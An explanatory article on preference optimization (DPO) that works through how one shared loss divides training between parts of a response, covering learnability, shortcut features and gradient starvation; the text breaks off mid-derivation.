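# Uneven learning across the parts of a response in preference optimization

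## Preference training and the claim about easy segments

Preference optimization is a stage in training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, mark the better response in each pair, and adjust the model to favour the better kind. The mark applies to the whole response, even though its parts, such as a greeting, a description of the situation, a chain of reasoning and a conclusion, do different jobs. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Preference Optimization Improves Spatial Reasoning in VLMs*, argued that models trained with a popular method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), may therefore learn descriptions too well and reasoning too little. If the pattern is general, preference training could improve a model's politeness and descriptions while leaving its reasoning much the same.

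### From tokens to preference pairs

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the response so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole response is then the product of its next-token probabilities, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, sets out:

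π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here π is the model, x the prompt, and y₁ to yₙ the tokens of the response y. If a three-token response has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, its probability is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. Over hundreds of tokens the product becomes extremely small, so practitioners work with logarithms. The logarithm of the product is a sum with one term per token, which makes it possible to discuss how training affects one part of a response.

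After pretraining on large amounts of text, a model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, the prompt "What is the capital of France?" may produce only more questions about capitals. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by raising the model's log-probability for each token in a set of example responses. Every token has its own target, but the training data includes no examples of what to avoid.

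Preference pairs supply those. A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one marked as preferred (or "chosen") and the other as rejected. The judge may be a person; in most of the popular datasets for DPO and its relatives, Lambert reports, it is now a strong AI model. To turn such choices into something a computer can optimize, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. It gives each response a hidden score r and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between the scores:

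P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, a lead of 3 about 95%.

A reward model estimates these scores. It is usually a language model with a small extra output layer that produces a single number, typically at the last token of the response. Developers train it so that the Bradley-Terry formula gives the judges' choices a high probability.

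Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. The standard recipe starts with SFT, goes on to train a reward model on preference pairs, and then lets the language model write responses, scores them, and shifts the model towards what scores well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied this to GPT-3 and produced InstructGPT, the best-known early example. The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a language model that strays too far from its starting point can end up with text that scores well for bad reasons. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward: a coefficient β times the KL divergence between the trained model and a reference model, the frozen copy from before preference training. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

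KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the sum over all responses y of π(y | x) × log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response, and it grows as the trained model puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference model.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The RLHF objective has a known best solution: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by e to the power r/β, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Solve that formula for the reward, and r equals β times log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss,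 a number for training to make small, that needs nothing except the two language models and the pairs:

LR(y) = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

Loss = −log σ(β × [LR(y⁺) − LR(y⁻)])

LR(y), the log-ratio of a response, is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if less likely. The bracket is the margin by which the preferred response y⁺ has gained on the rejected response y⁻. The function σ turns the margin, scaled by β, into the probability of the judge's choice, and −log turns that probability into a penalty. At the start, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so the margin is zero, σ gives 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. As the margin grows, the loss falls towards zero. Developers average the loss over all the pairs.

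The setting β determines how large the margin must be for the loss to become small. When β is 0.1, σ reaches 88% at a margin of 20; when β is 0.5, it reaches 88% at a margin of 4. A larger β therefore lowers the loss with less movement away from the reference model.

DPO spread because it is simple and takes little compute. Lambert's November 2026 edition still describes DPO and its relatives as widely used, although reinforcement learning tends to perform slightly better in comparisons and is now the main method for training specialized reasoning models.

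### One response, four segments

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so its log-ratio is too. If training doubles the probability of one token, for example from 0.2 to 0.4, that token adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the total. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) wrote the whole DPO loss in this token-by-token form. The tokens can also be grouped into segments, which are contiguous parts of a response that each have one function.

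The two responses below answer a question about the height of a kitchen island in a photograph. The wording is invented, but both lines of reasoning follow an example from Shen and colleagues.

| Segment | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Happy to help with that. | Sure, let's take a look. |
| Description | The island has two bar stools in front of it, and its top is a little higher than they are. | The photo shows a modern kitchen with an island. |
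| Reasoning | A bar stool is about 75 cm high and the island rises about 20 cm above it, so 75 + 20 = 95. | A counter is about 90 cm high and the island looks half as high, so 90 / 2 = 45. |
| Conclusion | The island is about 95 cm high. | The island is about 45 cm high. |

The segment margin is the log-ratio of a segment in the preferred response minus that of its counterpart in the rejected one. The four segment margins add up to the margin in the loss:

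Loss = −log σ(β × [M(opening) + M(description) + M(reasoning) + M(conclusion)])

Suppose that after some training the margins are 2 for the opening, 14 for the description, 3 for the reasoning and 1 for the conclusion. The total is 20, and with β at 0.1 the loss is 0.13. If the reasoning had 14 and the description 3 instead, the total and the loss would be the same. A developer who watches only the loss therefore cannot tell whether the model has learned to prefer the better reasoning or has mostly learned to prefer mention of the bar stools.

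Each segment's margin depends on the text before it. The model computes each token's probability given everything before it, so the sum is exact only if the log-ratio of the reasoning is computed with the same response's opening and description in place. The two reasoning segments in the table follow different descriptions, and their margin partly reflects that difference. Context also explains why a conclusion may contribute little. After "75 + 20 = 95", both the trained model and the reference model will give "95 cm" a probability close to one, so the log-ratio is close to zero. If both responses had opened with the same words, the opening's margin would be exactly zero, however much training had changed the probabilities the model gives to different openings. The analyst also chooses the boundaries between segments, which DPO does not use.

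### The claim and its premises

Shen and colleagues study how vision-language models, which take images as well as text, answer questions about distances, sizes and positions. They divide each response into a description segment and a reasoning segment, which includes the conclusion. Standard DPO, they write, applies one β throughout, "implicitly treating all response segments as equally learnable". They worry that the model will fit the easy descriptions too closely and leave the harder reasoning under-optimized. In support, they cite their own analysis of reward scores, which found descriptions easier to optimize, and note that reasoning segments are typically longer and take several inferential steps. They use this argument to motivate a version of DPO with a separate β for each segment.

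Others have made neighbouring complaints about single tokens. *Se-DPO* (2026) objects that DPO's plain sum treats all tokens as equally important to the preference. *TD-DPO* (2026), on dialogue for autism intervention, objects that irrelevant tokens dilute the training signal, and it lists about ten earlier methods that weight tokens, select them or give them richer supervision. Importance and learnability are different things, however. The digits "95" in the example are important whether or not they are easy to learn, and a cheerful opening may be easy to learn and of no importance at all. The claim of Shen and colleagues is about learnability, meaning how fast a segment's margin grows for a given amount of training signal. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

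1. Segments of a response differ in learnability.
2. One loss is shared by all the segments.
3. The easy segments satisfy that loss first.
4. The hard segments then receive too little training.
5. The easy segments are style and description, and the hard ones are reasoning.

Each of these can be false even if the others are true. There is good evidence for differences in learnability between whole behaviours. Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, used DPO to teach a model to answer Yes or No to statements typical of various personas. The loss fell faster for some personas than for others, including when the model learned two at once. But those responses are one word long, so the result may not hold for segments within a single response.

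Standard DPO by definition applies the same loss to the whole response, but this implies less than the phrase "equally learnable" suggests. A single β counts a unit of log-ratio the same wherever it occurs, but it does not make every unit equally easy to obtain or push every token equally hard. Rafailov and colleagues give an example from a model trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduced two errors, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The false words stood out in the token log-ratios, which stayed much the same elsewhere, although the model had only received labels for whole summaries. The example is hand-picked, and the paper presents it as qualitative, but it still shows that labels for whole responses can teach a model something about their parts.

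Whether easy segments satisfy the loss first depends on how much margin they can supply. If two descriptions barely differ, they may be easy to learn but still leave most of the required margin to come from other segments. Shen and colleagues count the length of reasoning segments as a difficulty, but a longer segment also adds more terms to the sum, which can increase the margin it supplies. *Se-DPO* reports that the tokens with the largest log-ratios late in training overlap little with those that had the largest early on. This is consistent with the idea that the model learns some parts first, and it suggests that the model learns other parts later.

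The phrase "too little training" in the fourth premise needs a standard for how much is enough. The training signal does shrink once a pair is ranked correctly by a wide margin, but a segment can get less training than its neighbour and still get enough. The natural test is what the trained model can do, and some results on that test go against the premise. In *Sequent-Prover* (2026), on formal reasoning that software can check, DPO's most consistent gains over SFT were in reliability and the quality of the reasoning traces. For the largest model, the rate of verified correct answers rose by 4.6 percentage points.

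The fifth premise does not follow from the other four, because they don't establish which segments are easy. If the rejected responses in a dataset always contained a glaring reasoning error, such as halving the height of a counter for no reason, while the descriptions were nearly interchangeable, the reasoning would be the easy segment. The first four premises would then predict that the descriptions are learned less. This case is plausible because Shen and colleagues found that the score gap between preferred and rejected responses was consistently smaller for descriptions than for reasoning. A score gap is not the same as learnability, but this result gives little reason to think the reasoning segments were hard to tell apart. To increase the margin, the model only has to tell the preferred segment from the rejected one. Producing sound reasoning may be much harder than describing a kitchen,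 but shifting probability from one given chain of reasoning to another may still be quite easy.

The fifth premise is attractive because it fits a common impression that preference training mostly changes style. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, but rejects the view that it is only about style. However, if judges like a warm tone and tidy formatting, their labels would teach style even if every segment were equally easy to learn. Larger gains in style than in reasoning therefore don't prove that easy segments crowded out hard ones.

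## What makes one part of a response easier to learn

The claim about easy segments assumes that some segments are easier to learn than others. Researchers usually call a pair or a segment "easy" because it has some other property that they expect to make learning faster, and they seldom measure how fast its margin grows. They have used at least five such properties.

Two cases help distinguish the five. In the first, the preferred responses in a dataset usually open with "Happy to help with that" and the rejected ones with "Sure, let's take a look". In the second, both responses give the same long proof, except that the rejected one has a minus sign where there should be a plus, which makes the proof invalid.

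| What "easy" can mean | Polite opening | Proof with one wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| The two versions lie far apart in the model's representations | To some degree, since the words differ | No, the texts are nearly identical |
| The same difference recurs across many pairs | Yes | No, the correct sign varies from proof to proof |
| The segment has many tokens | No | Yes, but all except one are the same in both versions |
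| The model already predicts the text | Yes | Mostly |
| A judge sees little difference in quality | Yes | No, one proof is valid and the other is not |

The proof is long and mostly predictable, which makes it easy to learn in two senses and hard in the other three. The opening is hard to learn in one sense, because it is short, but easy in most others.

### Distance between representations

Im and Li defined the first sense exactly for their persona task, where the right answer is Yes for statements that fit a persona and No for the rest. The model turns the prompt into a vector g(x) of d numbers. A final matrix W, the unembedding layer, has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and multiplying a token's row by g(x) gives that token's score. If training changes only W, the vectors stay fixed, and we can work out what DPO does step by step.

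Let μ₊ be the average vector of the statements that should get a Yes, and μ₋ the average for those that should get a No. Preference distinguishability is the distance between the two averages:

‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ = d^Δ

Writing the distance as a power of d is only a convenience. With 4,096 dimensions, a Δ of 1/4 means a distance of 8 and a Δ of 1/2 means a distance of 64. Im and Li's Theorem 4.1 then limits how far the matrix can move in t training steps:

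‖W(t) − W(0)‖ ≤ 6 β′ η t d^(Δ − 1/2)

Here η is the learning rate and β′ is β multiplied by the square root of d. The bound holds with high probability if Δ is at most 1/2 and the vectors don't spread too widely. The maximum change in the matrix is proportional to the number of steps and to the distinguishability. This maximum is eight times as large for a behaviour with a distance of 64 as for one with a distance of 8.

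The proof of Im and Li's next theorem adds a lower limit, which is needed to show that the more distinguishable behaviour moves faster. If the vectors cluster more tightly around their averages, then for a limited number of steps the Yes row moves by at least β′ηt/16 × d^(Δ − 1/2), which depends on distinguishability in the same way as the upper limit. The first step shows why. Each Yes statement pushes the Yes row towards its own vector, and each No statement pushes it away from its own. Whatever the two groups have in common cancels, leaving only the difference between their averages.

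To test the theorem, Im and Li used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic that has 500 statements that fit each persona and 500 that don't. They trained the last layer of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, separately on each of five personas, which ranged from a believer in average utilitarianism, the least distinguishable, to a Buddhist, the most distinguishable. The matrix moved roughly in proportion to the number of steps. It moved much faster for the more distinguishable personas, and their loss also fell faster. The theorem doesn't cover training all the model's parameters, but when Im and Li did so, the order of the personas stayed the same on both the training statements and new ones. The order also held for values of β from 0.001 to 1 and for a second model, Mistral-7B.

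### Several behaviours at once

Real preference data mixes many behaviours, and they share each update. For behaviour i, let bᵢ be the average vector of its Yes statements minus the average of its No statements. Im and Li show that the first DPO update is proportional to b̄, the mean of all the bᵢ, and that the resulting gain for behaviour i is proportional to the dot product b̄ · bᵢ. They scale this into a priority level, where b* is the longest of the bᵢ:

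Pᵢ = (b̄ · bᵢ) / (‖b̄‖ ‖b*‖)

For example, two behaviours with b₁ = (4, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1) are orthogonal, so learning one neither helps nor hinders the other. The mean b̄ is (2, 0.5), with a length of about 2.06. Their dot products with b̄ are 8 and 0.5. Dividing both by 2.06 × 4 gives priorities of about 0.97 and 0.06.

A fourfold gap in distinguishability produces a sixteenfold gap in priority because two effects multiply. A more distinguishable behaviour contributes more to the shared update, and it also gains more from any movement in its own direction.

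Priority also depends on the angle between b₁ and b₂. If b₂ were (1, 0), the same direction as b₁, its priority would be 0.25, because most of what the model learned for the first behaviour would also help with the second. If b₂ were (−1, 0), its priority would be −0.25, and the first update would make the model worse at the second behaviour. The orthogonal case seems the most realistic for personas. A follow-up paper, *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (Im and Li, 2024), found that the vectors for different personas share a large component but are nearly orthogonal once it is subtracted.

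Im and Li also trained Llama-2-7B on pairs of personas. When they paired a persona that only pretends to want to help humans with a risk-seeking one, which have a large gap in priority, the loss for the higher-priority persona fell clearly faster. The two losses stayed closer together for a persona that wants to influence the world and a Muslim one, which have a small gap. Training all the parameters gave the same pattern.

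The priority level describes only the first update, and distinguishability changes during training. After full DPO training, the Yes and No statements were further apart. When Im and Li then reversed the labels, the trained model learned the reversed preferences faster than the original model did. How easily a model learns a preference therefore depends on its earlier training as well as on the text.

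Besides the one-word answers, two things make these results hard to carry over from behaviours to segments. The guarantees cover only the last layer, and Im and Li measure the distance between two groups of prompts. The two responses are Yes and No in every pair, so the theory has no term for how different they are.

### From one word to many

The follow-up, *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Im and Li, NeurIPS 2025), tracks the margin of each training example and calculates how much every other example adds to it. That influence is the product of two main factors: whether the two examples prefer the same token over the same alternative, and how similar their vectors are. The influence also shrinks as the model gets the other example right.

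For longer answers, Im and Li split the reward into one term per token. Every part of the resulting formula still includes the similarity between vectors, along with factors that depend on whether the same token occurs elsewhere in the data and on the model's probability for that token. They don't offer a guarantee for this case.

Still, the two factors suggest why the polite opening and the wrong sign might behave differently. Each can be treated as a choice between two tokens: "Happy" or "Sure" for the opening, and plus or minus for the sign. Suppose the vector before the choice is (10, 1) in half of the examples and (10, −1) in the other half. All contexts share the 10. For the proof, the second number indicates which sign is correct.

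- In the greeting, every pair pushes "Happy" above "Sure". The pushes add up, and their average is (10, 0). The gain for each example is the dot product with its own vector, which is 100.
- In the proof, half the pairs push plus above minus and the other half do the reverse. The shared part cancels, the average push is (0, 1), and the gain for each example is 1.

The greeting's margin grows a hundred times as fast as the sign's at the first step, although both cases involve a single token and the sign matters far more. The numbers are invented, and the calculation covers only the last layer. Training the whole network can make the model's representations of the two kinds of context more distinct, as it did with the personas. But the example shows that the sign is harder to learn because the model has to work out from the context which sign is correct, whereas it can learn the greeting without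 regard to context.

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, studied a case closer to the proof, although they worked with reward models rather than DPO. For the layer that turns the vector h at the end of a response into a score, they show that the size of an update is exactly

|σ(r⁺ − r⁻) − 1| × ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. The first factor measures how wrong the model is about the pair, and the second how far apart it represents the two responses. For the rest of the network, the same product gives an upper limit, up to a constant. If the model is equally wrong about two pairs, and one pair lies ten times closer together, the scoring layer gets an update one tenth the size.

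This matters for reasoning because correct and incorrect reasoning can look alike. Xie and colleagues give the example of two programs that differ by a logical error. On RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs for testing reward models, the reasoning pairs were closest together on average and produced the smallest updates. Xie and colleagues rescaled the loss to give close pairs more weight. Across four combinations of model and dataset, accuracy on reasoning pairs rose by an average of 5.3 percentage points, and in one case from 67.1% to 74.6%. Accuracy in the other categories changed less and sometimes fell.

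That is the best evidence so far that reasoning can be under-trained because differences in reasoning are hard to detect. But it compares pairs rather than parts of one response. A reward model must also fit the whole response into one final vector, which can easily omit a single wrong sign. In DPO, the sign has its own term in the sum, so the problem may be milder.

### Differences that recur

Distinguishability is the distance between the averages of the preferred and rejected examples, so it already depends partly on recurrence. Large differences between the examples largely cancel in the averages if their direction varies, while a small difference that is always in the same direction remains.

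Evidence from outside preference training suggests that networks learn such average differences early. *Position* (2026), an argument for studying how models change during training, cites work showing that networks learn how classes differ in their means before they learn more complex statistics. It adds that the bias may instead be towards patterns that occur unusually often.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how far a recurring feature can take a model. They consider datasets in which one fixed model writes all the preferred responses and a smaller model writes all the rejected ones. Suppose the first model shows some feature in a share p⁺ of its responses and the second in a share p⁻. Someone who looked only at that feature could pick the preferred response with accuracy

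1/2 + 1/2 × |p⁺ − p⁻|

If the larger model opens politely 90% of the time and the smaller one 30% of the time, choosing the response with the polite opening, and guessing when both or neither has one, picks the preferred response in 80% of pairs. More data of the same kind doesn't weaken this shortcut. By contrast, a plus sign in a particular line of a proof is about equally common in both sets of responses, so looking for one does no better than guessing.

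Curci and colleagues found many such shortcuts. For two datasets of answers to school mathematics problems, they trained a simple classifier on formatting features such as bold text, but not length. It ranked a preferred response above a rejected one 83% of the time in one dataset and 100% in the other. Models trained with DPO on data from a single pair of generators ranked the training pairs more accurately than models trained on data from many generators, but did worse on benchmarks. One small model gained 4.8 percentage points on average from the varied data and lost 0.1 from the single-pair data.

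An AI judge also chose the better response in the varied data, which accounts for some of the difference. When Curci and colleagues used nine generators without a judge, three of the four models they trained did better on average than with a single pair, though still much worse than with the judged data. They didn't remove the formatting features directly, so the evidence that these features caused the harm is indirect, but it fits the theory. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) makes the same point with a simplified model of DPO, in which features that merely accompany the preference add to the margin just as the relevant ones do.

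A lesson is also harder to learn when few examples share it. In Im and Li's follow-up, when every concept has the same number of examples, the limits on how fast margins grow are inversely proportional to the number of concepts. They trained Llama-2 on 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 personas, and its margins grew more slowly with more personas. A greeting that appears in every pair is like a single concept with the whole dataset as its examples, while sign errors that each depend on a different piece of algebra are more like thousands of concepts with one example each.

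### Long segments and predictable ones

A long segment adds more terms to the log-ratio, but they increase its margin only where the two versions differ. In the proof, everything before the wrong sign is the same in both responses and cancels exactly, leaving only the sign and its effect on the probabilities of later tokens. The two proofs therefore have almost no margin between them, even though two equally long descriptions in different words could have a large one. Token count alone is a poor guide to how easily a segment is learned, although it does matter in some vision-language training.

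If a model already writes polite openings, a preferred opening is easy for it to produce but has little left to gain, because its probability cannot exceed 1. An opening with a probability of 0.5 under the reference model can reach a log-ratio of at most log 2, or 0.69, while a chain of reasoning with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ could in principle reach 69. Training also has less effect on tokens that the model already predicts with confidence. The probability of the rejected opening can keep falling, however, so even a predictable opening can build up a large margin if the model learns to avoid the rejected one.

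### Quality gaps and representation gaps

Papers disagree about the fifth sense of "easy". In Im and Li's theory, a larger gap between preferred and rejected examples means faster learning. But Shen and colleagues, who weight description and reasoning separately, give more weight to the segment with the larger gap because they regard it as "harder-to-learn".

Shen and colleagues' gap is a difference in quality scores, while Im and Li's is a distance between vectors inside the model being trained. Shen and colleagues score descriptions for accuracy and spatial correctness, and reasoning for logic and spatial correctness, then subtract the rejected segment's score from the preferred one's. Their gap depends on the text and the scoring method, so it would be the same whichever model they trained. Im and Li's gap can differ between models and change during training.

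Either gap can be large while the other is small. The proof with a wrong sign has a large quality gap and probably a tiny representation gap. The two polite openings have almost no quality gap but use different words. Both gaps can also be large, as when one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies.

For whole responses, the evidence suggests that pairs with a larger quality gap tend to be learned faster, contrary to what Shen and colleagues assume. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, call a pair easier when the gap between its ratings is larger. They drew three sets of 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, according to the size of the gap, and trained Llama-3-8B on each with DPO. On the set with the largest gaps, the loss fell fastest, the margins grew largest and the trained model performed best. In a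 similar comparison in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025), models trained on pairs at least three points apart satisfied 83.2% of the constraints in a test of instruction following, against 80.9% for models trained on pairs one point apart.

That paper's explanation is that large quality gaps make the labels more reliable, because a judge's mistake is less likely to reverse the order of two responses whose scores are far apart. This could matter a good deal in practice, since Pang and colleagues found that about half the pairs in UltraFeedback differ by less than one point. But responses with very different ratings probably also differ more in their wording, and neither experiment separates the two effects. The wrong-sign proof would be a useful test because the two texts are nearly identical, but a judge who spots the error will label them reliably.

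According to *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025), some developers want to collect pairs with the strongest possible contrast in quality, while others want minimal differences. Won, Lee and colleagues argue that the rejected responses should reflect the particular change developers want to make to the reference model, rather than aim for a certain quality gap, with more weight on responses that the improved model would produce less often.

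The smaller score gap for descriptions could support or weaken the claim about easy segments. If segments follow the same pattern as whole responses, the model should learn reasoning faster, because reasoning has the larger score gap. If most of the rejected reasoning differs from the preferred reasoning by a single step, the results of Xie and colleagues suggest that the model would learn reasoning more slowly. The answer depends on how the pairs were made, and a developer would have to measure the segments in the model itself to find out.

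## How one shared loss divides training between segments

If a model learns descriptions faster than reasoning, the reasoning might still improve as much as it would have on its own. Easy segments hold back hard ones only if progress on the description reduces the training that the reasoning receives. DPO makes this possible because its loss depends only on the total margin.

### Two segments and one signal

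Let F_desc be the segment margin of the description and F_reason that of the reasoning, which here includes the conclusion. Leaving out the opening, the loss for one pair is

Loss = −log σ(u), where u = β(F_desc + F_reason)

A small rise in u lowers the loss by σ(−u) times that rise, and this factor is the training signal. It starts at 0.5, when u is zero, and saturates as u grows, meaning that it shrinks towards zero. Rafailov and colleagues consider the factor important because, in their experiments, training with a version of the loss without it could make the model degenerate.

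Each training step moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The gradient of F_desc, written g_desc, lists how much F_desc would change with each parameter, and g_reason does the same for F_reason. A step with learning rate η adds ηβσ(−u)(g_desc + g_reason) to the parameters, so the margins change by about

Change in F_desc = ηβσ(−u) × (k_desc + c)

Change in F_reason = ηβσ(−u) × (k_reason + c)

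Here k_desc and k_reason are the squared lengths of the two gradients, and c is their dot product. If the gradients are orthogonal, c is zero, each segment's k directly measures its learnability, and the margins grow in the ratio k_desc : k_reason. Since σ(−u) appears in both lines, growth in the two margins slows together, and any increase in u from the description weakens the training signal for the reasoning.

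In a hypothetical example, β is 0.1, k_desc is four times k_reason, both k values stay constant, and training runs until u = 3. The signal has then fallen to σ(−3) = 0.047, about 9.5% of its starting value. The total margin is 3 / 0.1 = 30, with 24 from the description and 6 from the reasoning. Training on the reasoning alone until u = 3 would have given the reasoning a margin of 30.

That comparison exaggerates the harm, because the reasoning trained on its own would need five times as many steps to reach that value. In the same number of steps, it would reach only about 14. The table shows this equal-step comparison for several stopping points.

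| Training stops at | Signal left | Reasoning margin, trained with the description | Reasoning margin, trained alone for as many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0.5 | 76% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| u = 1 | 54% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| u = 3 | 9.5% | 6.0 | 13.9 |
| u = 6 | 0.5% | 12.0 | 43.6 |

The description has the larger margin mainly because its k is larger, and this would be true even if each segment had its own loss. Sharing a loss accounts only for the gap between the last two columns. That gap is negligible if training stops early, but by u = 6 the reasoning has little more than a quarter of the margin it would have had with its own loss. Making up for this with more training is impractical, because under the shared loss the reasoning's margin reaches 30 only at u = 15, which takes roughly 150,000 times as many steps as reaching u = 3.

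Whether a reasoning margin of 6 is enough depends on the reference model. That margin shifts the odds toward the chosen reasoning by a factor of about 400, which is plenty if the reference model gave both lines of reasoning equal probability. If it gave the rejected reasoning a log-probability 10 higher, the trained model still gives the rejected reasoning a log-probability 4 higher, even though the loss for the pair is almost zero.

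### Gradient starvation

Researchers described this effect in image classifiers before DPO existed. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named it gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They analysed a small network that can recognise a class by either of two features. Every example of the class has feature A, but only some have feature B. Neither feature occurs outside the class, so B is as reliable a sign as A. In examples with both, the training signal for B shrinks as the network learns A. They proved that if a tenth of the examples have B, the network is at most 72% confident about an example with only B by the time it is 99.99% confident about one with only A.

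They also brightened the dogs and darkened the cats in a set of photographs, then trained a network to tell the animals apart. It classified altered test photographs perfectly but got only 43.2% of the unaltered ones right, which is worse than guessing. The training photographs also showed the animals' shapes, but brightness had been enough to make the loss small.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the network's final response to the second. For a simplified network with two features, they proved that this happens when the features differ in strength and occur in the same examples. The features are orthogonal in their analysis, so starvation doesn't require overlapping gradients. A description and a line of reasoning in the same preference pair meet both conditions if their k values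 differ. The proof covers logistic loss, the type DPO uses.

Their experiments suggest that the lost feature is often recoverable. In one, the colour of a handwritten digit predicted its label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Pezeshki and colleagues raised test accuracy from 23.7% with ordinary training to 68.4% by adding a penalty on the size of the network's outputs. The maximum was 75% because of noise in the labels. The network still learned the colours, but its predictions from them were less confident, so the shapes could outweigh them. Pezeshki and colleagues compare the situation to a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Once a network has learned to follow the arrows, nothing in training pushes it to learn chess, although the book contains what it would need. They add that starvation can help, since a network that ignores weaker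 features may overfit less.

Simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions rather than complex ones, helps explain which feature a network learns first, while gradient starvation concerns what happens afterward. A rule such as "prefer the response with the polite opening" is simpler than one for checking arithmetic. But the bias depends on the network and the data. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used images that joined a simple digit to a more complex photograph, and changing only the network's activation function changed which half it relied on. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest combined description of a rule and the data it leaves unexplained. With little data, a simple shortcut gives the shortest total. With more data, the shortcut's errors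 add up until a complex rule gives a shorter total, despite being longer itself. If the shortcut makes no errors, however, adding data does not favor the complex rule.

The nearest parallel within preference optimization comes from recommendation systems. *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of DPO that compares one preferred item with the average of several rejected ones inside a single loss. Beyond a certain number of rejected items, recommendations got worse although the loss kept falling. Most of the rejected items were already easy to tell from the preferred one, but the share of them that the model ranked wrongly or could barely separate grew from 6.3% to 7.6% during training. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the easy items dominating the gradient. A loss shared between segments has a similar mathematical structure,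 although segments are not rejected items. In both cases, several terms of unequal difficulty add up inside one σ, and the easy ones can lower the loss on their own.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lacks this structure because each token has its own term in the loss. Learning a greeting therefore does not shrink the signal for a later calculation. It can still interfere with learning the calculation through the shared parameters, but that is a different problem and can also arise in DPO. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that common, easy tokens hold back the learning of rare, important ones in SFT too.

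### Overlapping gradients and their sizes

The 24-and-6 split is based on orthogonal gradients, but the segments share the model's parameters, so their gradients may not be orthogonal. With k_desc = 4 and k_reason = 1, their dot product c can lie anywhere from −2 to 2. The table shows how a total margin of 30 would divide if c stayed constant.

| Overlap c | Description margin | Reasoning margin |
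|---|---|---|
| 2 (same direction) | 20 | 10 |
| 1 | 21.4 | 8.6 |
| 0 (orthogonal) | 24 | 6 |
| −0.5 | 26.25 | 3.75 |
| −1 | 30 | 0 |

If c is positive, learning to describe the kitchen correctly also helps the model prefer the correct reasoning about it. This seems plausible when both depend on noticing the bar stools. If c is below −1, the reasoning margin falls while the loss improves.

Some evidence suggests that gradients within a pair overlap. *GAW-PO* (2026) compares the gradient of each token in the rejected response with the preferred behaviour, and penalizes the token less when they are closely aligned. This raised the average score on 11 benchmarks by 0.97 points over standard DPO. The gain is modest, and the method compares preferred with rejected text rather than description with reasoning. Still, the method would make little sense if all the gradients were orthogonal.

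The example also assumed that the description has the larger k, which *ConfPO* (2025) gives reason to doubt. It found that tokens the model predicts with high confidence had smaller gradients throughout training. Training only on low-confidence tokens worked better than training on all tokens, while training only on high-confidence tokens helped little or made the model worse. A stock description consists largely of predictable words, so its k may be small. Reasoning that contains unexpected numbers or steps could have the larger k and crowd out the description.

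*TAB-PO* (2026) shows that if both responses begin with the same description, the description's tokens cancel in the DPO gradient. k_desc is then zero, and the reasoning receives all of the training signal.

### Pairs that style cannot rank

Looking at a single pair exaggerates saturation, because σ(−u) is computed separately for each pair in the dataset. If the model has learned to prefer polite openings, σ(−u) is small for pairs in which only the preferred response is polite and large for pairs in which only the rejected response is. Training on the second kind of pair works against the learned preference.

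If each kind of pair is equally common, the pushes cancel from the start and the model gains nothing on average by favouring politeness. Suppose instead that a style cue points to the preferred response in a share p of the pairs and to the rejected one in the rest. With nothing else to learn from, the model increases its preference for the cue until the two pushes balance, which happens when σ(u) equals p in the pairs that the cue ranks correctly. The signal is then 1 − p in those pairs and p in the others, for an average of

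p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

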